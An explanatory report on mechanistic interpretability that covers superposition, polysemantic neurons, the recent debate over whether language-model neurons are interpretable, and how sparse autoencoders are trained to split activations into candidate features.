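# Sparse autoencoders and polysemantic neurons: the linearity and sparsity assumptions, and the causal tests their features need

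## Neurons, activations and features

A neural network computes its outputs using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand, the developers of a language model can say what data they trained it on, but usually not how it arrives at a given answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out those steps by measuring the numbers a network computes between input and output, and by changing some of them to see what happens.

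Many neurons, the individual numbers in certain layers of a network, are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several things with no apparent connection. This makes it hard to understand a network by studying its neurons one at a time. To address this difficulty, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate, shallow network, on the internal numbers of the network under study. The SAE rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. Whether the network itself computes with those patterns depends on how networks store information, and researchers need experiments to find out.

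### From text to activations

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. The length of the list is the vector's number of dimensions. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector at one word can depend on a noun five words earlier. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately.

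Each part adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At each position:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer takes weighted sums of the stream's numbers as input and adds its results back to the stream, which does no processing of its own. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

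In its simplest form, the MLP first multiplies the stream vector by a matrix of input weights, which gives a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A second matrix brings the result back to the stream's length. A neuron is one number in the middle list, after the nonlinear function. An activation is the whole list of numbers that a layer computes for one input position, such as the middle list of an MLP or the residual stream at a given layer.

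Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, so the neurons' outputs have to share dimensions.

After the last layer, the network turns the final stream vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities for the next token. Researchers often work with the logits directly, because the difference between two of them is a simple measure of how probable the model makes one token relative to the other. After "The parents", for example, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" compares the plural verb with the singular. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to study grammatical agreement on pairs of inputs such as "The parents" and "The parent".

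### Directions and dot products

An activation with two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and the geometry needed for thousands of dimensions is the same. A direction is an arrow of length one. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. In a layer with two neurons, the dot product of the activation (3, 4) and the direction A = (0.6, 0.8) is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which means that the activation extends 5 units along A. Its dot product with the direction B = (0.8, −0.6) is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so it does not extend along B. A and B are orthogonal, or at right angles, because their dot product is zero. Adding any amount of one to an activation therefore leaves the activation's dot product with the other unchanged.

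Now suppose the network stores one property of the text along A and an unrelated one along B, and that both are present with strength 5. The activation is 5A + 5B = (7, 1). Its dot product with each direction is 5, so both strengths can be recovered exactly. The individual neurons have values of 7 and 1, neither of which is the strength of either property. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two directions turned by 45 degrees from the neuron axes to show that each neuron can respond to both properties while the directions remain orthogonal and no information is lost. A plane cannot contain a third direction orthogonal to both. Any network that stores more properties than it has dimensions must therefore let some directions overlap, and the superposition hypothesis holds that real networks do so.

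The model itself uses dot products. The input to an MLP neuron is the dot product of the stream vector with that neuron's input weights (plus a constant in many models), so a later layer can pick out direction A as easily as it can pick out a single number. If we rotated the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly the same, so there is no special reason to study the stream's individual numbers rather than other directions.

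The middle list of an MLP is different, because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately and a rotation would change the result. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for the coordinates of such layers. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call any single number in a layer's output a neuron. This report uses the narrower definition, which reflects a real difference. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could account for a model's verb agreement, and the sets they built from MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than those they built from the numbers in the MLP's output. A privileged basis makes properties more likely to line up with neurons, but does not guarantee that they will.

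### Three things called a feature

The term "feature" is central to this field but has no settled meaning. *'Feature' is overloaded terminology* (2024), a post by Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes three uses. A feature can be an attribute of the input, such as being in English. It can be the pattern of activity with which a network represents that attribute, for instance a direction in layer 32. It can also be an element that a discovery tool such as an SAE has learned, as in "feature 3242". Smith objects that the third use assumes the tool's output matches something the network computes with, which may not be true.

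The first two uses also differ. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's content, which is what it represents, and its vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing. Whether a model represents the user's age is a question about content, while whether it does so with one neuron or a direction across many is a question about vehicles. Researchers can answer either question without answering the other.

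The term "feature" is hard to define exactly. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first is any function of the input, which seems wrong because an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car" would count as much as "cat" does. The second is any property that humans understand, but this excludes whatever a network has discovered and people have not, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might rely on. They prefer the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it is also difficult to check because the larger network is usually hypothetical.

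Later authors disagree about how much the word "feature" should imply. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature as a subspace of activation space, such as a line or a plane, and leave whether it means anything to further evidence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, a feature corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, and strengthening or suppressing it should change the behaviour associated with that concept. A subspace that the model doesn't use could therefore be a feature under the first definition but not the second.

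From here on, a feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents. A latent is a unit in the hidden layer of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and is only a candidate for a feature. Smith proposed this usage, and part of the literature has adopted it, including *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). Many papers, including those by Arora and colleagues and by Joshi and colleagues, still use "SAE feature" to mean a latent. The distinction separates questions that are easily confused, such as whether the network represents numbers at all, where and in how many dimensions it does so, and whether a latent in a particular SAE captures that representation well.

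### Correlational and causal claims

The correlational claim that a unit is active when X is present is easily mistaken for the causal claim that the network uses the unit to do Y, but the two need different evidence. For example, a car's fuel needle at empty reliably predicts that the engine will soon stop, but bending the needle back to full won't keep the engine running, because the fuel in the tank determines both where the needle points and whether the engine runs.

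For a network, suppose that some neuron is high after "The parents" and low after "The parent", and that the pattern holds over a thousand such pairs. The correlational claim is then secure: the neuron carries information about grammatical number. To test the causal claim, a researcher runs the model on "The parents", sets this one neuron to the value it has after "The parent", lets the rest of the computation proceed, and looks at the logits. If the logit of "are" exceeded that of "is" by 4 before the change and by 1 after it, the change has cost 3 points of the model's preference for the plural verb. Mueller and colleagues call this quantity the indirect effect:

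indirect effect = measure in the normal run − measure in the run with the unit set to another value

If the difference stays at 4, either no later layer uses the neuron for this purpose or other units make up for its loss. The correlation is as strong as before in both cases.

Researchers often use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from an activation. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output, and they recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses. The difference between correlation and causation also matters for safety. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on something that often accompanies toxic text, such as the mention of a demographic group. In either case, the model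 would behave similarly on many inputs, but a refusal mechanism based on toxicity would be much more likely to work on new inputs.

Joshi and colleagues also use refusal to show what each kind of evidence can establish. If an activation predicts refusals, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute the refusal, since an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activation and the refusal. If editing the activation changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown a causal effect under the conditions tested. This does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's refusals. A researcher can also ask what change to the activation would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that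 got through. Joshi and colleagues call this a counterfactual question and argue that averages over many prompts cannot settle it. They place both training an SAE and labelling its latents by the text that activates them at the correlational level.

Causal evidence also depends on the contrast the experimenter chose. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment that copies activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. This can locate the units that matter for the difference between the two countries, but not the units that carry what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

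### The choice of units

Both kinds of claim require a unit of analysis, and there are many candidates. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists work on single neurons, directions, circuits of interacting components and the geometry of whole populations of neurons, and treats these as compatible descriptions at different scales. Each has practical drawbacks. Neurons are already part of the network, so a researcher can examine them one by one, but what a network represents need not line up with individual neurons, as Mueller and colleagues stress. Directions are more flexible, but there are infinitely many, so finding the relevant ones takes an additional tool, such as a probe or an SAE, that brings its own assumptions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) notes that methods that learn without labels also bring their own assumptions,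 and warns that an analysis based on the wrong units is bound to fail. In many cases, its results favour units formed by multiplying two vectors, one for an item and one for the item's role, which is a different structure from a plain sum of directions.

Researchers still study neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the verb agreement of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, when every other MLP neuron was held at its average value. With a better method of selecting units, neurons did about as well as SAE latents on this task. The result covers only one narrow grammatical task, but it is evidence against the common belief that neurons are too tangled to be useful.

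Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level, and units that work well for controlling a model's output may work poorly for detecting deception. Researchers who want to explain or change a particular behaviour must still choose units in which to describe the network, and be able to justify their choice.

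## Polysemantic neurons and the superposition explanation

Few current interpretability tools use a network's neurons as their basic units. The usual argument against using neurons is that many of them are polysemantic. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions, and so cannot give every feature its own neuron. If that explanation is right, rotating the axes will not separate the features either. Researchers would then need an overcomplete set of directions, meaning one with more members than the space has dimensions, and they train sparse autoencoders to find one.

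Each step of this argument can fail independently. Polysemanticity can have other causes, some of which have simpler remedies. In late 2026, several researchers also disputed that most neurons are polysemantic.

### Early evidence against neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also traced a circuit in which a car detector in one layer seemed to pass its signal to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. They took this to mean that the network was spreading the car feature over neurons that also detect other things, and that later layers could recover it from those neurons.

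The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists several earlier reports of this problem. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in image models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020 Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns for each neuron they examined in a small language model.

Two projects from 2023 produced much worse figures, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 and checked how well each explanation predicted the neuron's values. Only 5,203, or 1.7%,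 captured more than half of the variance.

Many people concluded from these ratings that neurons were hopeless to interpret, but the ratings depend on the explainer as well as the neuron. A neuron scores badly if it has no simple function or if the explainer uses the wrong evidence, such as the words before the current position when the neuron's function is to predict the next word.

### A toy model of superposition

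Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show how superposition could arise. For *Toy Models of Superposition* they generated artificial inputs, each of which is a list x of feature values. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The vector h is therefore the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, so multiplying h by it gives the dot product of h with every feature's direction. The vector b then adds a constant to each result. Training adjusts W and b to bring the output as close to x as possible, weighting errors on some features more heavily than errors on others.

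Substituting the first equation into the second gives the output for a single feature:

output for feature i = ReLU( (wᵢ · wᵢ) xᵢ + sum over all other features j of (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term contains the value that the network should return. The sum is the interference, the error in reading feature i that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with its own. If all directions are orthogonal, every dot product in the sum is zero and there is no interference. With more features than dimensions, some of these dot products must be nonzero, so the network either leaves features out or reads them with some error.

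Whether a network stores more features than it has dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of varying importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

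Interference does harm only when a feature's neighbours are active. If five features are independent and each is active on 20% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 26% of inputs. If each is active on 10%, the figure is about 8%. As features become rarer, the harm from sharing falls quickly, while the benefit of storing an extra feature falls more slowly, because the feature is still useful whenever it occurs.

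The pentagon also shows what the ReLU contributes. Take five directions of length one, 72 degrees apart, and suppose one feature is active with value 1 and the rest are zero. Before the constants are added, each feature's readout is the dot product of its direction with the active one, which is 1 for the active feature, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, the correct value for inactive features. A constant of −0.31 would also remove the false readings on the neighbours, but it would lower the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Training has to balance these errors.

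A real network has much more room for features than a two-dimensional example suggests, because the number of *almost* orthogonal directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that real networks may behave like noisy versions of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. They also found that toy networks can do some computation on features in superposition, such as taking absolute values. In their experiments, the switch between storing a feature in superposition and not doing so was abrupt, and they call it a phase change.

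These results show that training *can* produce superposition in a natural setting, but not how far it happens in language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In the basic toy model, the experimenters choose the features, make them independent and train the network only to copy them. The training also penalises every positive interference, however small, whereas a real network might disregard small amounts. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites some indirect evidence for this: sparse autoencoders that round small values down to zero did better on a real language model than those that do not.

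### Two features in one dimension

The antipodal pair is the smallest case of superposition, and it can be worked out by hand. Two features with values x₁ and x₂, neither of them ever negative, share a single number. The first has the direction +1 and the second has the direction −1, so

h = x₁ − x₂

To read the features back, the network computes ReLU(h) for the first and ReLU(−h) for the second. Suppose that each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. There are then four kinds of input:

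| Active features | Share of inputs | Example (x₁, x₂) | h | Readout of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| First only | 4.75% | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| Second only | 4.75% | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Both | 0.25% | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0 |

The readout fails only in the last row, where both features are active and partly cancel, so the reading is too low. This happens on one input in 400 overall, but on 5% of the inputs where the first feature is active.

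Without the ReLU the result is far worse. A linear readout multiplies h by some number and adds a constant. Let the two features have the same variance V, which measures how much their values spread around their average. Because they are independent, h has variance 2V, and its covariance with x₁ is V. The best linear readout then explains this share of the variance of x₁:

V² / (V × 2V) = 1/2

Half of each feature's variance remains unexplained at any level of sparsity. The second row of the table shows why. A linear readout cannot set negative values to zero, so whatever h adds to the reading of one feature, it subtracts from the reading of the other.

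The ReLU readout improves as the features become rarer. If active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it leaves 40% of the variance unexplained when each feature is active half of the time, but only about 2.6% when each is active 5% of the time. Shi and colleagues use the same two-feature case to argue that anyone claiming superposition has to specify the decoder, the procedure that reads the features back. Under their definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and one decoder of a stated type recovers each of them to a stated accuracy. An MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to a dot product, so it can read an antipodal pair correctly, but a researcher who used a purely linear readout on the same number would conclude that half of the information was missing.

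### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition makes polysemanticity unavoidable in a layer with more features than neurons, but a layer can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, when two orthogonal features lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own coordinate and removes the polysemanticity. No rotation can do this for a layer in superposition. Suppose a layer has 10,000 dimensions and the world contains ten million possible features. If the network represents ten of them, a researcher only has to find the right ten axes, but if it represents a million, there are too few axes to give each feature its own.

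*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives several reasons why features may not align with neurons, even though a privileged basis favours alignment. Training often stops at a good but suboptimal solution. If the features are sparse, training also does little to separate them, because mixing them causes errors only on the few inputs where both are active. Features that tend to occur together may share a neuron because one weighted combination of them is nearly as useful as two separate values.

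Sometimes the computation itself requires a mixture. A layer of ReLU neurons cannot multiply two numbers x and y directly, but it can approximate squares out of straight segments and use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

The neurons in such a layer respond to x + y or to x − y and compute exactly what the multiplication needs. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time would see neurons that react to both inputs and might call them polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions.

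Polysemanticity can also be incidental, a possibility that Shi and colleagues treat separately. A network starts from random weights, and two features may happen to have their largest initial weights on the same neuron. Training can then strengthen both connections, so the features end up sharing that neuron even though others were free. Adding neurons would make such collisions rarer but would not rule them out.

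In all these cases features are still directions, but some networks may encode features in other ways. In experiments on InceptionV1, researchers at the company Conjecture multiplied all the activations in one layer by a constant, which changes the length of the activation vector but not its direction. The network's answer sometimes changed completely, for example from "cougar" to "fire screen". If a feature were simply a direction, with its strength given by the length along it, scaling should change the strength of the cougar feature but leave the answer as "cougar". A network could also, in principle, memorise facts in something like a binary code, where no single direction means anything. Mathematicians have constructed such networks, but they need weights so extreme that ordinary training probably never produces them.

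These explanations are hard to tell apart in real networks. The post that lists them offers no proven case of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and it attributes a substantial part of what researchers observe to superposition. Some evidence from image models suggests that rotation matters too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, which are the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations that were also easier to interpret. Since there are never more principal components than dimensions, this improvement did not require an overcomplete dictionary.

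### A second look at InceptionV1

In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the interpretation of InceptionV1 that he had helped establish. He now says the circuit in *Zoom In* was not a case of superposition. If the network had stored the car feature across the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it from that particular combination, and he has found none that does. He adds that the car circuit is the only example of its kind he ever saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

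He also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had originally contained almost no neurons he could interpret. He applied architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and kept the model size and the training data the same. He judges 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons in the retrained network to be easily interpretable. For that network, this is a strong objection to the usual explanation that polysemantic neurons result from a shortage of neurons, because the retrained version has no more neurons than the original.

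Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes. Under the superposition hypothesis, smaller networks should combine more unrelated things in each neuron. He reports that their neurons instead cover broader concepts. For example, a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for them. Elhage and colleagues' basic toy model could not have shown this, because its features were independent, so there was no broader concept to merge them into. Real images have plenty of such structure, and when Elhage and colleagues gave their toy network correlated features, it sometimes did merge them. However, whether a neuron covers one broad concept is partly a matter of interpretation, and Cammarata describes his essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

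### What counts as one job

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand another 2 to 4%. His 90% estimate is far higher than the 2023 figure of 1.7%, partly because of what he counts.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's value. Neurons in most recent language models are gated. Each computes two dot products with the residual stream, passes one of them (the gate) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. The product can be negative, unlike the output of a plain ReLU neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the two dot products have four possible sign combinations, and that a neuron can behave quite differently under each. A tool that examines only large positive values will miss some of this behavior.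 Looking at the signs separately therefore makes sense, but it also affects the count. A neuron that stored two unrelated features as an antipodal pair, one for each sign, would appear in Cammarata's figures as two clean poles, so the 90% is compatible with some superposition of this simplest kind.

The other decision is how much variety one job may contain. Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's job extends to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture to someone who sees it only at the end of training. In another of his examples, the tool caused the mistake. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool had analysed only the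 preceding text, but the neuron often turned out to be predicting that the next word would be "boat".

Cammarata acknowledges that the number is imprecise. It comes from preliminary audits and depends on the threshold for weak values, since a neuron's weaker responses tend to cover a wider range of related things. It also depends on whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, considering only strong values, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He wants readers to treat any such score as a rough indication rather than a measurement.

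The position paper *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* explains why such counts differ so much. Researchers call a unit monosemantic, the opposite of polysemantic, on at least five grounds. The unit may fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play a single causal role, or resist being split into smaller parts. A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The low 2023 ratings came from asking whether someone could describe what makes a neuron fire. The studies that followed Cammarata's essay put more weight on what a neuron does to the rest of the network.

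### Testing neurons by their effects

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The researchers kept the neurons with the strongest values at each token and set the other 92.2% of neurons in the selected experts to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures its prediction error, by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their values are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

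To count a neuron's jobs, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it on a given input and which later neurons use its output. They grouped inputs on which these connections were similar and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way, so by design this method finds fewer jobs than a person would by reading the texts. They defend this choice by arguing that inputs can seem unrelated until one understands the computation they share. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

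Research agents, meaning language models that run their own experiments, then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron's subject. A description of a neuron about Colorado, for example, can pass without being exact about where the neuron stops firing. In a harder test, the model predicted the neuron's value at each token where that value was high, and the predictions replaced the real values. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

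*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes when it fires. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. If that vector mixes two unrelated concepts, the neuron adds both whenever it fires, even when only one fits the context. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

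One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, this neuron is as polysemantic as the one for cats and cars. But it has a single causal role, because in both contexts it makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name.

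The 1% figure bears directly on superposition among neurons. If a network spread each feature over many neurons and used every neuron for many features, a firing neuron would normally add several unrelated things to the stream, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted ones. Shone and Dunlap rarely see such mixtures. However, their figure is a percentage of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it covers only concepts contributed *at the same time*. The share of neurons that respond to unrelated inputs is certainly higher. They also confirm part of the older picture, finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent things related to the fact.

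### Replies to the neuron studies

The critics have so far focused on the claim that only a few neurons matter at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep on every token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total. Three other families showed the same trend, with increases between 1.4-fold and sixfold. Explaining a single prediction neuron by neuron would therefore take more work on a larger model, even if every neuron in it were perfectly clean.

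inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% depends on what Tigges and colleagues left out. Besides the experts that the router selects, their model has a shared expert that is always on, and they did not ablate any of its neurons. Once these neurons enter the count, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If one ranks all the neurons together, it needs 12% to stay within the same loss. This is still a small fraction, and it leaves the main finding about sparsity standing in a weaker form.

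In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting, because a neuron that receives only a narrow range of tokens will look specialised whatever it does. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

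These measurements do not test Cammarata's estimate of 90%, because they measure sparsity, which concerns how many neurons matter on one input. Polysemanticity concerns how many things one neuron does across inputs, and a network could have little of either or a great deal of both. inneratom-ai plans a separate study in which people or models label neurons, to test the estimate directly.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results rest on. People want to interpret a model partly in order to anticipate what it will do in unusual situations, and descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail there. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, on system prompts and on jailbreaks. The point applies to the loss figure as well. A rise of 2.9% is an average over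 many tokens, and an average can stay low while the model gets much worse on a few rare inputs that happen to matter.

Studies that judge neurons by their inputs still find several meanings in many of them. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system in which several language models work together to group the texts on which a neuron fires strongly by pattern and explain each pattern. In three open models, these explanations matched the neurons' values better than explanations written in a single pass. A single short label is therefore often a poor guide to when a neuron will fire. This is compatible with Shone and Dunlap, since a neuron with two patterns of input may have one effect.

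### Superposition in the residual stream

Nearly all of this concerns MLP neurons rather than the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is near its full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference for the network to work. The burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also points to a method that splits a model's weights into separately useful parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If each part corresponds to something the network computes, the MLPs had enough neurons to do without superposition.

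The ratio of neurons to dimensions supports the distinction. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Their output vectors therefore cannot all be orthogonal, although any two may overlap only slightly. If Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has its own function, the stream has to carry far more features than it has dimensions. Neurons that duplicate one another, or whose contributions a later layer removes, would lower the ratio, but they would have to be extremely common to bring it down to one. Clean neurons in the MLPs are thus a reason to expect superposition in the stream.

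An overcomplete set of directions would then be necessary after all, at least for the stream, but it need not come from a sparse autoencoder. The neurons' output vectors already form such a set without further training. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used selected neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' vectors cover only what the MLPs write to the stream, which also carries the token embeddings and the output of every attention layer. To find features in those other parts, a researcher still has to learn the directions from the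 activations.

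## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from activations alone, without labels or a predefined list of features. It turns each activation into a list of numbers, called latents, and is trained to rebuild the activation from that list. The list is usually several times longer than the activation, so an autoencoder with no other constraint could just copy its input. Training therefore also pushes most of the latents to zero. The autoencoder then has to rebuild each activation from a few nonzero latents, and researchers hope that these match the features present in the text.

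### Training the autoencoder

Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and save one layer's activations. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ran a small transformer on 40 million passages and saved activations at 250 positions in each, 10 billion in all. They shuffled the activations so that each training batch drew on many passages, then trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of them without repeating any.

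The encoder, the first half of the autoencoder, computes the latent values:

z = f(W_enc(x − b) + c)

Here x is the activation, and b is a learned vector that starts out as a kind of average activation. The matrix W_enc has one row of weights for each latent, and multiplying by it gives the dot product of x − b with each row. The vector c adds a constant to each result. In the basic design f is the ReLU, so a latent is active only if the activation extends far enough along its row.

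The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latent values:

x' = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. If we call the columns d₁ to dₙ, the output is

x' = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

This formula builds in the linearity assumption. Whatever the network's features are like, an SAE can represent an activation only as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a latent value. The reconstruction error, x − x', is the part of the activation that the sum does not reproduce.

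Training adjusts b, c and both matrices to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = |x − x'|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latent values. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers usually also fix the length of every dictionary direction at one. Otherwise, halving all the latent values and doubling all the directions would halve the penalty without changing the output.

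The loss does not depend on what the language model does with the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the model's output can then serve as an independent check. Because of this, training can also produce latents that describe regularities in the text but play no part in the model's computation.

A latent's encoder row and dictionary direction can differ. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, forced them to match, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also represent it. Bricken and colleagues let them differ and found that when several latents had similar dictionary directions, training moved their encoder rows further apart, which made the latents easier to tell apart. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda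 found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its dictionary direction.

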